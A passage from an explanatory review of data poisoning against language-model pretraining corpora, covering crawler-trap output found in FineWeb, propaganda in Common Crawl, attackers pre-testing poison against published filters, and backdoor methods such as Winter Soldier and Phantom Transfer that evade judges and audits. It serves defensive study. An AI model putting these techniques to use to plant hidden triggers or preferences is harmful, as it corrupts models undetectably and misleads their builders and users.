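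The other five failed before any filter was involved. One site blocked AI crawlers, one returned only "too many requests" messages, one served ordinary blog posts, and one needed a browser to assemble its text. Common Crawl had no record of the fifth, which was the only independent copy of Poison Fountain among the eight. So the count includes no poison from a website owner who had merely adopted the tool.

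The researchers ran the archived pages through their rebuilt pipelines. Of the pages from the Nepenthes maze, 3.0% survived FineWeb's pipeline, 6.1% survived C4's and 5.9% survived DCLM-Baseline's. These rates were within a few percentage points of those for pages the researchers had generated themselves. All ten archived code documents from Poison Fountain passed the StarCoder2 pipeline, but with so few documents, the true rate could be as low as 72%.

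They also looked for the output in the released FineWeb corpus. FineWeb's crawls ended in June 2025, when Nepenthes was the only maze in the archive, with 53 pages captured across four crawls. The researchers scanned the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from two of these crawls. Those two crawls had captured 36 of the maze's pages, and one of them was in FineWeb. The page is Markov-generated nonsense about baseball and Las Vegas, but FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. Its timestamp matches Common Crawl's capture to the second, so there is little doubt about where it came from.

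One page out of 36 is about the number expected at a survival rate of 3.0%. But finding one page is also compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 14%, so the result confirms that generated text can get through but doesn't show how often.

If the 3.0% rate is right, the number of pages Common Crawl archives limits the attacker more than filtering does. Getting 250 pages into FineWeb would take about 8,300 archived pages. Common Crawl archived 511 pages from the maze in six months, so at that pace an attacker with one such site would need about eight years.

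### Propaganda sites

Somebody who wants pages archived can do much better. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's research laboratory DFRLab, searched Common Crawl for pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish automatically at high volume. It found 37 archived articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The network's sites give crawlers a full list of their pages, which makes them easy to copy. If these articles survived at the same rate as Nepenthes' nonsense does in FineWeb, about 1,200 would remain. Readable news prose would probably survive more often.

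Nobody has yet measured how many survived. DFRLab tested older material by giving a large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening of an article and checking whether the model produced the rest. The model completed, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

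DFRLab takes this as a sign that captured text does not always end up in the training data. That is true in general, but the test can't show that Meta's filters removed the site. Models mostly memorise text that is repeated many times in the training data, so pages that appeared only once could have influenced Llama even if it can't reproduce any passage from them.

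## Do published recipes and strict filters help the attacker?

HalfLife's 0.13% applies to an attacker who comments on pages at random. An attacker can do better against some corpora because their builders have published the filters, so anyone can test a text before posting it. Graf and colleagues name DCLM, FineWeb and Olmo as projects that reveal their exact data sources and share their curation tools.

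| Corpus | Filter code | Cutoffs | Quality classifier | Finished corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| FineWeb | Public | Public | None, but FineWeb-Edu's is public | Public |
| Dolma 3 | Public | Perhaps not all | Public | Public |

Outsiders can use these releases. *Anti-AI in the Wild* rebuilt the FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline pipelines, ran the classifiers and searched FineWeb for a particular page, although none of its researchers had helped build either dataset. This is less clear for Dolma 3, which has a separate quality cutoff for each topic. Graf and colleagues used these cutoffs, but one of the group works at the Allen Institute, so this doesn't show that outsiders have them. An outsider could probably estimate a missing cutoff by scoring the finished corpus with the public classifier and looking at the lowest scores in each topic.

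### Testing a text before planting it

An attacker who downloads a corpus filter can test millions of texts without the builder seeing any of them, and learns which rule rejected each one that fails. By contrast, a spammer usually has to send a message to find out whether a mail provider's filter will block it, and the provider may notice.

An attacker who comments on other people's pages can run the filters first and comment only on pages that pass. At HalfLife's rates, getting 250 comments into the corpus takes about 6,300 attempts on pages that accept comments, mainly because the filters drop most of those pages. If the attacker chose only pages that passed, the remaining loss would come from extraction, which keeps 71.9% of comments, so about 350 attempts would be enough. Nobody has tested this, and the estimate ignores everything the attacker can't simulate.

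Even with a published recipe, the attacker still doesn't know when the crawler will return, whether a moderator will delete the comment first, or whether deduplication will keep another copy of the page instead. A builder may also train on only a sample of the documents that pass the filters. And a published recipe describes a corpus that already exists, while the attacker needs to get into the next one, for which the builder may have added filters.

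### An attempt to optimise comments

Graf and colleagues tested how much feedback from the filters helps an attacker who can change only the comment. The attacker's assistant, the language model GPT-4.1, wrote a comment with a given message. A program inserted the comment into a simulated page and ran the page through extraction and filtering, and the model used the results to revise the comment. The messages were false facts, defamatory claims about public figures, and statements meant to confuse a model about who made it. The comments did not become significantly more likely to survive over successive rounds.

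Disguising the planted comments better could have helped the attacker only a little. Planted comments survived filtering 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for comments already on the pages. If a perfectly disguised comment did as well as an existing one, survival would rise by less than two percentage points. In one example, the planted comment said that gravity does not exist in Australia. The resulting text had a quality score of about 0.003, some 300 times the cutoff for its topic, so a higher score would have made no difference.

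The test covers only short comments on pages that somebody else wrote. Published rules help an attacker much more when they write the whole page, because they then control everything the filters measure. In the page-format test, for example, putting a full stop at the end of each paragraph got most of the nonsense through FineWeb's pipeline. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how far attackers could exploit open recipes.

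### Should builders keep their filters secret?

Keeping a recipe secret helps most against attacks that depend on exact settings, such as the size to which the pipeline shrinks images, the hash functions used in deduplication, or how the tokenizer splits words. It helps much less against fluent false text, which passes most surface rules even if its writer has never seen them.

Keeping filters secret also prevents outsiders from finding their faults. *Anti-AI in the Wild* relied on FineWeb's public filter code to show that the pipeline responds to punctuation rather than meaning, and on the public corpus to confirm that it included a page from a crawler trap. Public access also let researchers find the biases of C4's word list. Outsiders can't run such checks on commercial pipelines, which are secret, so we don't know whether those are any better. But publishing a fault also alerts attackers,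 and it protects nobody until the pipeline's builders fix it.

Developers can publish some parts of their filtering work and withhold others. O'Brien and colleagues released the code of their biology filter but, as a precaution, not their dataset of filtered pretraining data. Withholding the dataset may be only a small obstacle, because the researchers started from DCLM's public corpus and somebody with the code could probably reconstruct much of it.

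A better compromise is to publish the filters after data collection ends. No new page can enter the corpus by then, so publishing them can't help anyone poison it. It could still help attackers poison later corpora that reuse the same filters. A builder could limit this risk by choosing new hash functions and a new random sample for each corpus, which adds almost no work and leaves outsiders just as able to inspect the old one.

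### What leading laboratories disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how many of 100 kinds of information they disclosed about their main models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, though 55 of the 100 items were new and some of the others had become stricter.

Thirty-four items concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Three of these cover the methods a company uses to process its data, their purpose, and how it carries them out. Mistral and Midjourney met none of the 34, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic met at most three each. Anthropic's points were all for acquiring data, so it got none for processing it. IBM met all 34, which suggests that the other companies could disclose more.

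A company can also release a model without releasing its recipe. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their models in the study, but each met at most a third of the items on acquiring data.

Since January 2026, a California law has required developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must say whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. But the law does not define how much detail a summary needs, according to the business news site PYMNTS. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named specific datasets in its first summary. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls early compliance with this law and a similar European one "broad and vague". Such a summary gives an attacker little help, but it also doesn't let outside researchers test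 a filter.

Even this much disclosure is in dispute. xAI argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets, and has asked an appeals court to stop California from enforcing the law against it. The court had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Companies keep their data pipelines secret more because of competitors and lawsuits than because of poisoning. PYMNTS reports that developers regard their choice and treatment of data as valuable intellectual property that rivals could copy. Copyright cases also give companies a reason to say little about what they trained on, according to both Orr and Wan et al. A company that keeps its pipeline secret has therefore not necessarily designed it to resist attack. O'Brien et al. found that several leading developers mention removing harmful text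 before training, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it checked the result.

Attackers also know little about the laboratories' crawlers. Orr notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, and that outsiders don't know how these find new pages or decide which to collect first. An attacker who owns a website can at least see in its log when a crawler that identifies itself has fetched a page, but one who comments on other people's sites can't.

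### How filtering changes the poison fraction

A filter can remove most of the poison from a crawl and still leave a corpus in which poison is more common. Suppose that a crawl has *N* documents and that a share *f* of them is poisoned. If a share *p* of the poisoned documents and a share *c* of the clean ones survive, the corpus contains *Nfp* poisoned and *N*(1 − *f*)*c* clean documents. *N* cancels out, and the new poison fraction is

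*f*′ = *fp* / ( *fp* + (1 − *f*)*c* )

When poison is rare, the denominator is nearly *c*, so filtering multiplies the poison fraction by about *p*/*c*. The fraction rises if poisoned documents pass the filter more often than clean ones, no matter how many documents are removed in total.

For example, take 1,000 poisoned documents in a crawl of 100 million, with *p* = 40% and *c* = 10%:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
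|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 1,000 | 400 |
| Clean documents | 99,999,000 | 9,999,900 |
| Poison fraction | 0.001% | 0.004% |

The filter removed 600 poisoned documents, but the poison fraction is four times as high as before.

### Does the number matter or the fraction?

If a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned documents, the filter in this example helps the builder by removing some of them. The 400 that remain are still more than the 250 that sufficed in the main experiments by Souly and colleagues. With *p* = 20%, only 200 would remain, which might be too few, even though the poison fraction would have doubled.

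Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor worked about equally well at poison rates from 0.1% to 5% once the model had seen the same number of poisoned samples, so a higher poison rate alone did little to help the attacker.

The poisoned fraction of the training tokens matters more to an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Quadrupling it multiplies the damage by 4<sup>*a*</sup>, where *a* is the exponent in Halder and colleagues' formula.

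The poisoned fraction also matters when a builder repeats the filtered corpus. Suppose the builder in the example had planned to train on 100 million documents. Only about 10 million are left after filtering, so the model trains on each one ten times, including the 400 poisoned documents. That makes 4,000 exposures to poisoned documents, compared with 1,000 if the builder had trained once on the unfiltered crawl. When the amount of training is fixed, the number of exposures is proportional to the poisoned fraction.

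Nobody has shown that training on one poisoned document ten times is as effective as training once on each of ten different ones. But a result from Souly and colleagues suggests that repetition might help the attacker considerably. A model learns in steps, each based on a batch of samples. When the researchers put more poisoned samples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total to succeed, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. Repeating a corpus would provide such steps, since the copies of a document would mostly fall into different batches.

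The amount of repetition varies widely. O'Brien and colleagues trained on their filtered data for slightly more than one pass to match the amount of training the unfiltered model received. Their strictest filter removed 8.42% of the main documents, so the model saw the remaining ones only about 9% more often on average. In the Olmo 3 example, pages in the top 5% by quality appear seven times, and so would a poisoned page that scored that well.

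### Compared with what?

FineWeb's filters kept 13.0% of Poison Fountain's text and 8.7% of raw Common Crawl pages. With these rates, the formula gives a poison fraction 1.5 times as high after filtering. But only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English. If all the surviving pages were in English, the filters kept about 31% of the English pages (8.7 / 28.1), and using that rate in the formula gives a lower poison fraction after filtering than before.

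An example shows that both calculations are correct. If 100 million raw pages include 1,000 Poison Fountain texts, about 130 of those texts survive, along with 8.7 million other pages.

| Poison as a share of | Before filtering | After filtering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 0.0010% | 0.0015% | × 1.5 |
| English pages | 0.0036% | 0.0015% | × 0.4 |

The second row is the useful one for someone building an English model, who would never have trained on the other languages. By that measure, FineWeb's pipeline reduces the poison fraction.

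Real technical documentation is sometimes a better comparison than English pages, because most of Poison Fountain's text imitates it and a model learning about a software library would otherwise learn from the real documentation. FineWeb's pipeline kept 1.6% of the imitation documentation and 0.3% of the real documentation, so the share of poison within this subject would rise about fivefold. This estimate is rough because 0.3% of the sample is only about six documents.

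The next table gives the ratio *p*/*c* for several comparisons. In the table, "English pages" are those that passed the pipeline's language filter. The researchers measured FineWeb's rate for these pages directly, and it is close to the estimate of 31%.

| Filter | Compared with | Poison kept | Other text kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | All raw pages | 13.0% | 8.7% | 1.5 |
| FineWeb | Raw English pages | 13.0% | 33.2% | 0.4 |
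| C4 | All raw pages | 50.8% | 15.3% | 3.3 |
| C4 | Raw English pages | 50.8% | 46.8% | 1.1 |
| C4 | Real documentation | 50.8% | 55.3% | 0.9 |
| DCLM's classifier alone | Raw English pages | 42.6% | 11.2% | 3.8 |

C4's apparent enrichment also nearly disappears with an English baseline. The last row already compares the poison with English pages and still shows enrichment. A builder who used this classifier as the only filter on English text would make Poison Fountain's output nearly four times as common in the filtered text.

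The full DCLM-Baseline pipeline kept only about one poisoned document and three or four raw pages, far too few to tell whether the pipeline makes poison rarer or more common.

A survival rate for poison means little unless it is compared with the survival rate of the text the model would otherwise have learned from. The right comparison is English web text for a general English model, or genuine writing on a subject if the question is about that subject.

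### Strict filters and informed attackers

A stricter filter does not by itself raise the fraction of documents that are poisoned. If it rejects poisoned and clean documents equally often, the fraction stays the same and the number of poisoned documents falls. But strictness does limit how far the fraction can rise. Even a filter that keeps every poisoned document can multiply the fraction by at most 1/*c*, where *c* is the share of clean documents it keeps. A filter that keeps half of the clean documents can at most double the fraction, and one that keeps 10% can raise it at most tenfold.

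An attacker who can run the filter has the best chance of approaching that limit. DCLM's classifier accepted 11.2% of raw English pages, so the limit for English text is about 9. Poison Fountain's text reached 3.8, and there is no sign that its developer tuned the text for this classifier.

The same filter also forces some attackers to plant far more documents than others. Suppose it keeps 10% of clean documents and an attacker wants 250 poisoned ones to get through. An attacker whose documents fare no better than average has to plant 2,500, while one who has tested every document in advance has to plant little more than 250. A stricter cutoff would barely raise that second number as long as the text can be rewritten to pass without spoiling the poison. Rewriting might spoil machine-optimised text that works only in its exact wording.

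## What can dataset builders do, and what can no filter catch?

Some defences protect a single step of the pipeline. Area averaging, for example, exposes pictures hidden by image scaling, and a list of invisible characters lets a builder delete them. Neither affects a false claim in ordinary prose. To stop such claims, a builder has to consider who could have written a text, check whether it is true, or change its wording.

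### Comments, sources and snapshots

Graf and colleagues propose three such changes but did not test them. One is to treat comments separately from the rest of the page, either by deleting them before extraction or by judging them on their own quality and date. Deleting comments would close the route that HalfLife measured. Deleting them before filtering would also stop commenters from getting other people's articles removed.

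Most comments should be easy to find, because WordPress runs on 85.2% of the pages where Graf and colleagues detected a comment system. The main drawback of removing comments is lost text. The systems they counted include forum software such as phpBB, and a forum's content is its users' posts. Judging comments separately would keep the useful ones, but it would also keep false ones that are well written.

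A builder could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Graf and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the pages with a comment system allow this, so the builder would lose little text. The builder would also gain little protection. If half of these pages were dropped at random, an attacker would need about 12,600 comments instead of 6,300 to get 250 into the corpus. The measure also does nothing against attackers who own the website.

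Snapshots of the same page from different crawls show which comments are new, and Graf and colleagues suggest treating pages with new comments as riskier. That rule would flag almost every snapshot of a busy blog. It also can't work for pages without an earlier snapshot, and 36% of the addresses in the December 2025 crawl were new. Snapshots may be more useful against short-lived changes. A builder who kept only text found in two snapshots several months apart would leave out false Wikipedia edits that someone had undone in between, but the corpus would always be months out of date.

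### Checking facts and code

*Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends that builders check factual claims, imported code libraries and what programs actually do. The least demanding of these checks did badly in its tests. Missing libraries were more common in real code than in Poison Fountain's code. The researchers also looked for invented names of functions and other program parts by comparing the names in code with a list from one half of The Stack. This wrongly flagged 61.5% of the genuine names in the other half, because no such list is complete.

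Running the programs, which the researchers did not try, would catch more. A test that saves a list and loads it again would expose the Swift file with the swapped branches. But the builder would need a suitable test for every file, the libraries the file depends on, and a safe place to run it. Many files are also fragments of larger projects and do nothing on their own.

A language model can look for errors without running anything, but the six models in the study agreed only weakly to moderately with the human judges (κ from 0.16 to 0.57). The published figures for the best model imply that it caught about 79% of the defective documents and wrongly flagged about 18% of the sound ones.

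If those rates held for a web corpus, a builder who dropped every flagged document would lose 18% of the clean text and cut the poisoned fraction to about a quarter of what it was (0.21 / 0.82). An attacker would have to plant nearly five times as many documents to get the same number past the filter. A current frontier model would probably do better, but at a tenth of a cent per document, checking the 9.7 billion documents that Olmo 3 had left after deduplication would cost almost $10 million.

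### Lists of known poisoning sites

People who run anti-AI tools often announce them in public, and dataset builders can block the announced addresses with almost no effort. A blocklist based on Reddit posts would have covered all three sites in the main count of *Anti-AI in the Wild*. It would have missed the two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which supplied 88.5% of the tool output that the researchers found in Common Crawl.

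Blocking Poison Fountain's address doesn't block other websites that forward crawlers to it. Searching for its known errors would not find those sites either, because every error the annotators confirmed occurred only once in 2,000 responses. A builder also has to verify each report of a poisoned site, or somebody could get a rival's site blocked by reporting it. An attacker who wants to stay hidden won't announce the attack.

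### Rewriting the pages

Some builders have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in documents that had passed the filters, with at least 257 documents for each kind. They split the text into paragraphs of up to 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Documents that kept it |
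|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| A question repeated after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting therefore works well against unnatural strings. For 250 to survive rewriting, an attacker would need about 21,000 gibberish documents but only about 380 false claims, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning. The rewriting prompt asked only for better style, so also asking the model to correct errors might remove more false claims.

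The method takes a lot of compute, since a model has to process and regenerate the whole corpus, and it may introduce new errors. Rewriting should come after quality filtering. Wikipedia-style paraphrases tend to get higher quality scores, so rewriting first could help the claims that survive it pass the filter.

### Testing a pipeline with harmless documents

A builder can measure a pipeline's weaknesses by planting harmless documents in it. HalfLife's simulated comments are a model for this. A fuller test would also include whole pages, code, hidden text and reworded copies. The planted documents could make false statements about an invented village, for example, so that they would do no damage if some escaped.

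The builder must be able to recognise the planted documents later. Adding an odd code to each one is risky, because a rare string can change a filter's decision and a rewriting step may destroy the code. It is safer to keep a separate list of the documents and follow their record numbers through the pipeline. Each planted document should also have a clean counterpart, so that the builder can compare the two groups' survival rates and see whether a step makes poison rarer or more common.

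Even if no planted document survives, the true survival rate may still be above zero. Suppose the rate is *p* and the builder plants *n* documents. The chance that none survives is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A test with 300 documents and no survivors therefore rules out only rates above about 1%. At 1%, an attacker could get 250 documents through by planting 25,000. Ruling out rates above 0.01% takes about 30,000 test documents.

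The pipeline should log which rule removed each document, because the overall removal rate can make protection look better than it is. FineWeb's pipeline removed 87% of Poison Fountain's text, but nearly all the removals came from one rule about words without letters. At 100 bytes per entry, a log covering the 252.6 billion documents that Olmo 3 started from would take about 25 terabytes.

The log can also help reveal exclusion attacks. A random sample of the removed pages would almost never include the few hundred that an attacker had targeted, so the builder should group removals by site, subject and rule, and compare each group with the same group from the previous crawl. If the list of obscene words suddenly removes most of a cycling site's pages, the builder can run those pages through the filter again without their comments. Pages that now pass were probably removed because of a comment.

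The builder must remove the planted documents before training. HalfLife covered only comments and automatically placed adverts, and even a broader test would find only the weaknesses its designer thought to look for.

### Poison that does not contain what it teaches

The checks described so far look for something in the text, such as a false statement, a trigger or a suspicious source. *Winter Soldier* shows that a model can learn a response during pretraining even though neither the response nor its prompt occurs in the training data. The method is meant to help dataset owners prove that somebody trained a model on their data, but an attacker could use it to plant a harmful response.

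The owner chooses a secret prompt *s* and a secret response *r*, both made of random tokens. The next step is to find a poisoned text *x* that affects a model's training as if the model had learned to answer *s* with *r*. During training, a program computes a gradient, a list that shows how changing each of the model's internal numbers θ would affect its predictions. The owner searches for a text whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for the secret:

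maximise cos( ∇<sub>θ</sub> log *p*(*r* | *s*), ∇<sub>θ</sub> log *p*(*x*) )

Text consists of separate tokens, so the owner can't adjust it gradually like the brightness of a pixel. The program therefore starts with a mixture of possible tokens at each position, adjusts the proportions to improve the match, and then draws actual tokens from the mixture.

In their standard setup, the researchers made 64 poisoned texts of 256 tokens for each secret and scattered repeated copies through the training data. They then trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and even 0.001% had an effect.

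To check a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and sees whether each token of the response is among the model's 20 most likely predictions. The tokenizer had 49,136 usable tokens, so a random token has a 20 in 49,136 chance of being among them. Five random tokens would all pass about once in 10<sup>17</sup> cases. For the largest model, with four secrets, the result had a probability of about 10<sup>−55</sup> if the model had not trained on the poison. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change significantly.

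Poison made with a model of one size also worked on models of other sizes, and poison from larger models worked better. But all these models shared a tokenizer. The 2025 preprint assumes that the owner knows the tokenizer and warns that the poison may not work with a different one. The 2026 ICLR conference version assumes only that the owner knows the model is a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

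This poison contains no trace of the secret, but it is obvious gibberish to a reader, and an NVIDIA quality classifier rejected all of it. Deduplication would probably weaken it too, because the experiments used repeated copies. SteganoBackdoor's examples read much more naturally, but the attack targets fine-tuning.

### Phantom Transfer

Poison can also consist of ordinary, correct answers. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) described how a model can acquire a preference for owls by training on number sequences from another model that has that preference. The effect largely disappears if the two models come from different families. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that works across families, but its experiments concern fine-tuning, not pretraining.

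The researchers told a "teacher" model, such as Gemma 3, to answer briefly and to love one target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher answered prompts from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions. The researchers then deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for the target, or in which GPT-5.1-mini detected any sign of the preference. The remaining answers look harmless. In one pro-Catholic dataset, the answer to a question about the capital of Spain is "Madrid."

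Models fine-tuned on these answers still often named the target when asked for their favourite leader, religion and so on, while models fine-tuned on brief answers without the preference almost never did. The attack worked on GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, among others, but its strength varied. With Reagan as the target, Qwen3 named him in 96% of answers and Gemma 4 in 6%.

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 measures on the datasets, including a control that removed a random tenth of the samples. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target afterwards. An "informed" defence had details of the attack or a clean version of the data for comparison.

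| Measure | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Unusual word frequencies | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Unusual word frequencies, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
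| Four embedding methods (lowest to highest) | 50–72% | 64–82% | 49–76% | 30–36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The measures failed for different reasons. The word-frequency filters mostly reacted to irrelevant features such as the formatting of program code. The informed judge removed only 1.4 to 5.8% of the samples, usually ones with a loose connection to the target. This low rate is not very surprising, because the judge was GPT-5.1-mini, the same model the researchers had already used to clean the poison, and a stronger judge might find more.

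The four embedding methods (activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest) look for unusual groups or outliers among the samples' embeddings. They were unlikely to work here because every sample in the dataset was poisoned, so there was no clean majority to compare with. The classifier was trained on actual poison for all four targets, but it sorted samples into five classes with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing. It stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the other three still worked.

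Paraphrasing cut the rate by more than half for three targets, which is more than the marginal effect the paper describes, although the rate for the United Kingdom went up. Each rate comes from about 50 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

The attack depends on the share of poisoned samples, not their number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned samples with 3,000 clean ones gave about the same result as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, and both mixes are 40% poisoned. The share probably matters because clean answers counteract a general preference. They would not counteract a backdoor, because they never contain its trigger. An attacker would struggle to poison such a large share of a web corpus, so builders who fine-tune a model on answers from somebody else's model are more exposed.

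*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives another reason for caution about extending these results to pretraining. It attributes the original effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Draganov and colleagues also used LoRA for their open models. Still, their results raise the question of whether a single model used to rewrite much of a pretraining corpus could pass on a hidden preference through its wording, though they did not test this.

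### Checking the trained model

If the data looks clean, a builder can still look for odd behaviour in the model. Draganov and colleagues asked their models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had GPT-5 judge whether something was wrong. It flagged every evaluation of models with the standard pro-Reagan poison, but also 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another, hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

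Triggers make these checks much less reliable. To backdoor the attack, the researchers had the teacher reword half the prompts with Reagan in mind and answer them with Catholicism in mind, and left the other half clean. Models trained on this data favoured Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. The backdoor survived the informed judge and paraphrasing, and direct questions revealed it far less often than they revealed the standard attack. A reversed version, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the favourite, worked much worse.

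An auditor might think to ask about Reagan, but could never guess a secret prompt like those in *Winter Soldier*, because there are more than 10<sup>1200</sup> possible sequences of 256 tokens.

Draganov and colleagues therefore suggest examining a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. This could reveal a change without the auditor finding the trigger, but they did not test it. The method is harder to apply to pretraining, which starts from random weights and so offers no earlier working model for comparison. The builder could instead compare against a model trained on more trusted data, but the two models would differ in many harmless ways.

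Some internal checks also have a mathematical limit. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* analyses kernel ridge regression, a simplified model of very wide neural networks. It proves that certain mislabelled examples can remain effective while the trace that spectral detection methods rely on shrinks to nothing. The proof covers only one family of detectors in this setting, so other ways of inspecting a language model may still work.
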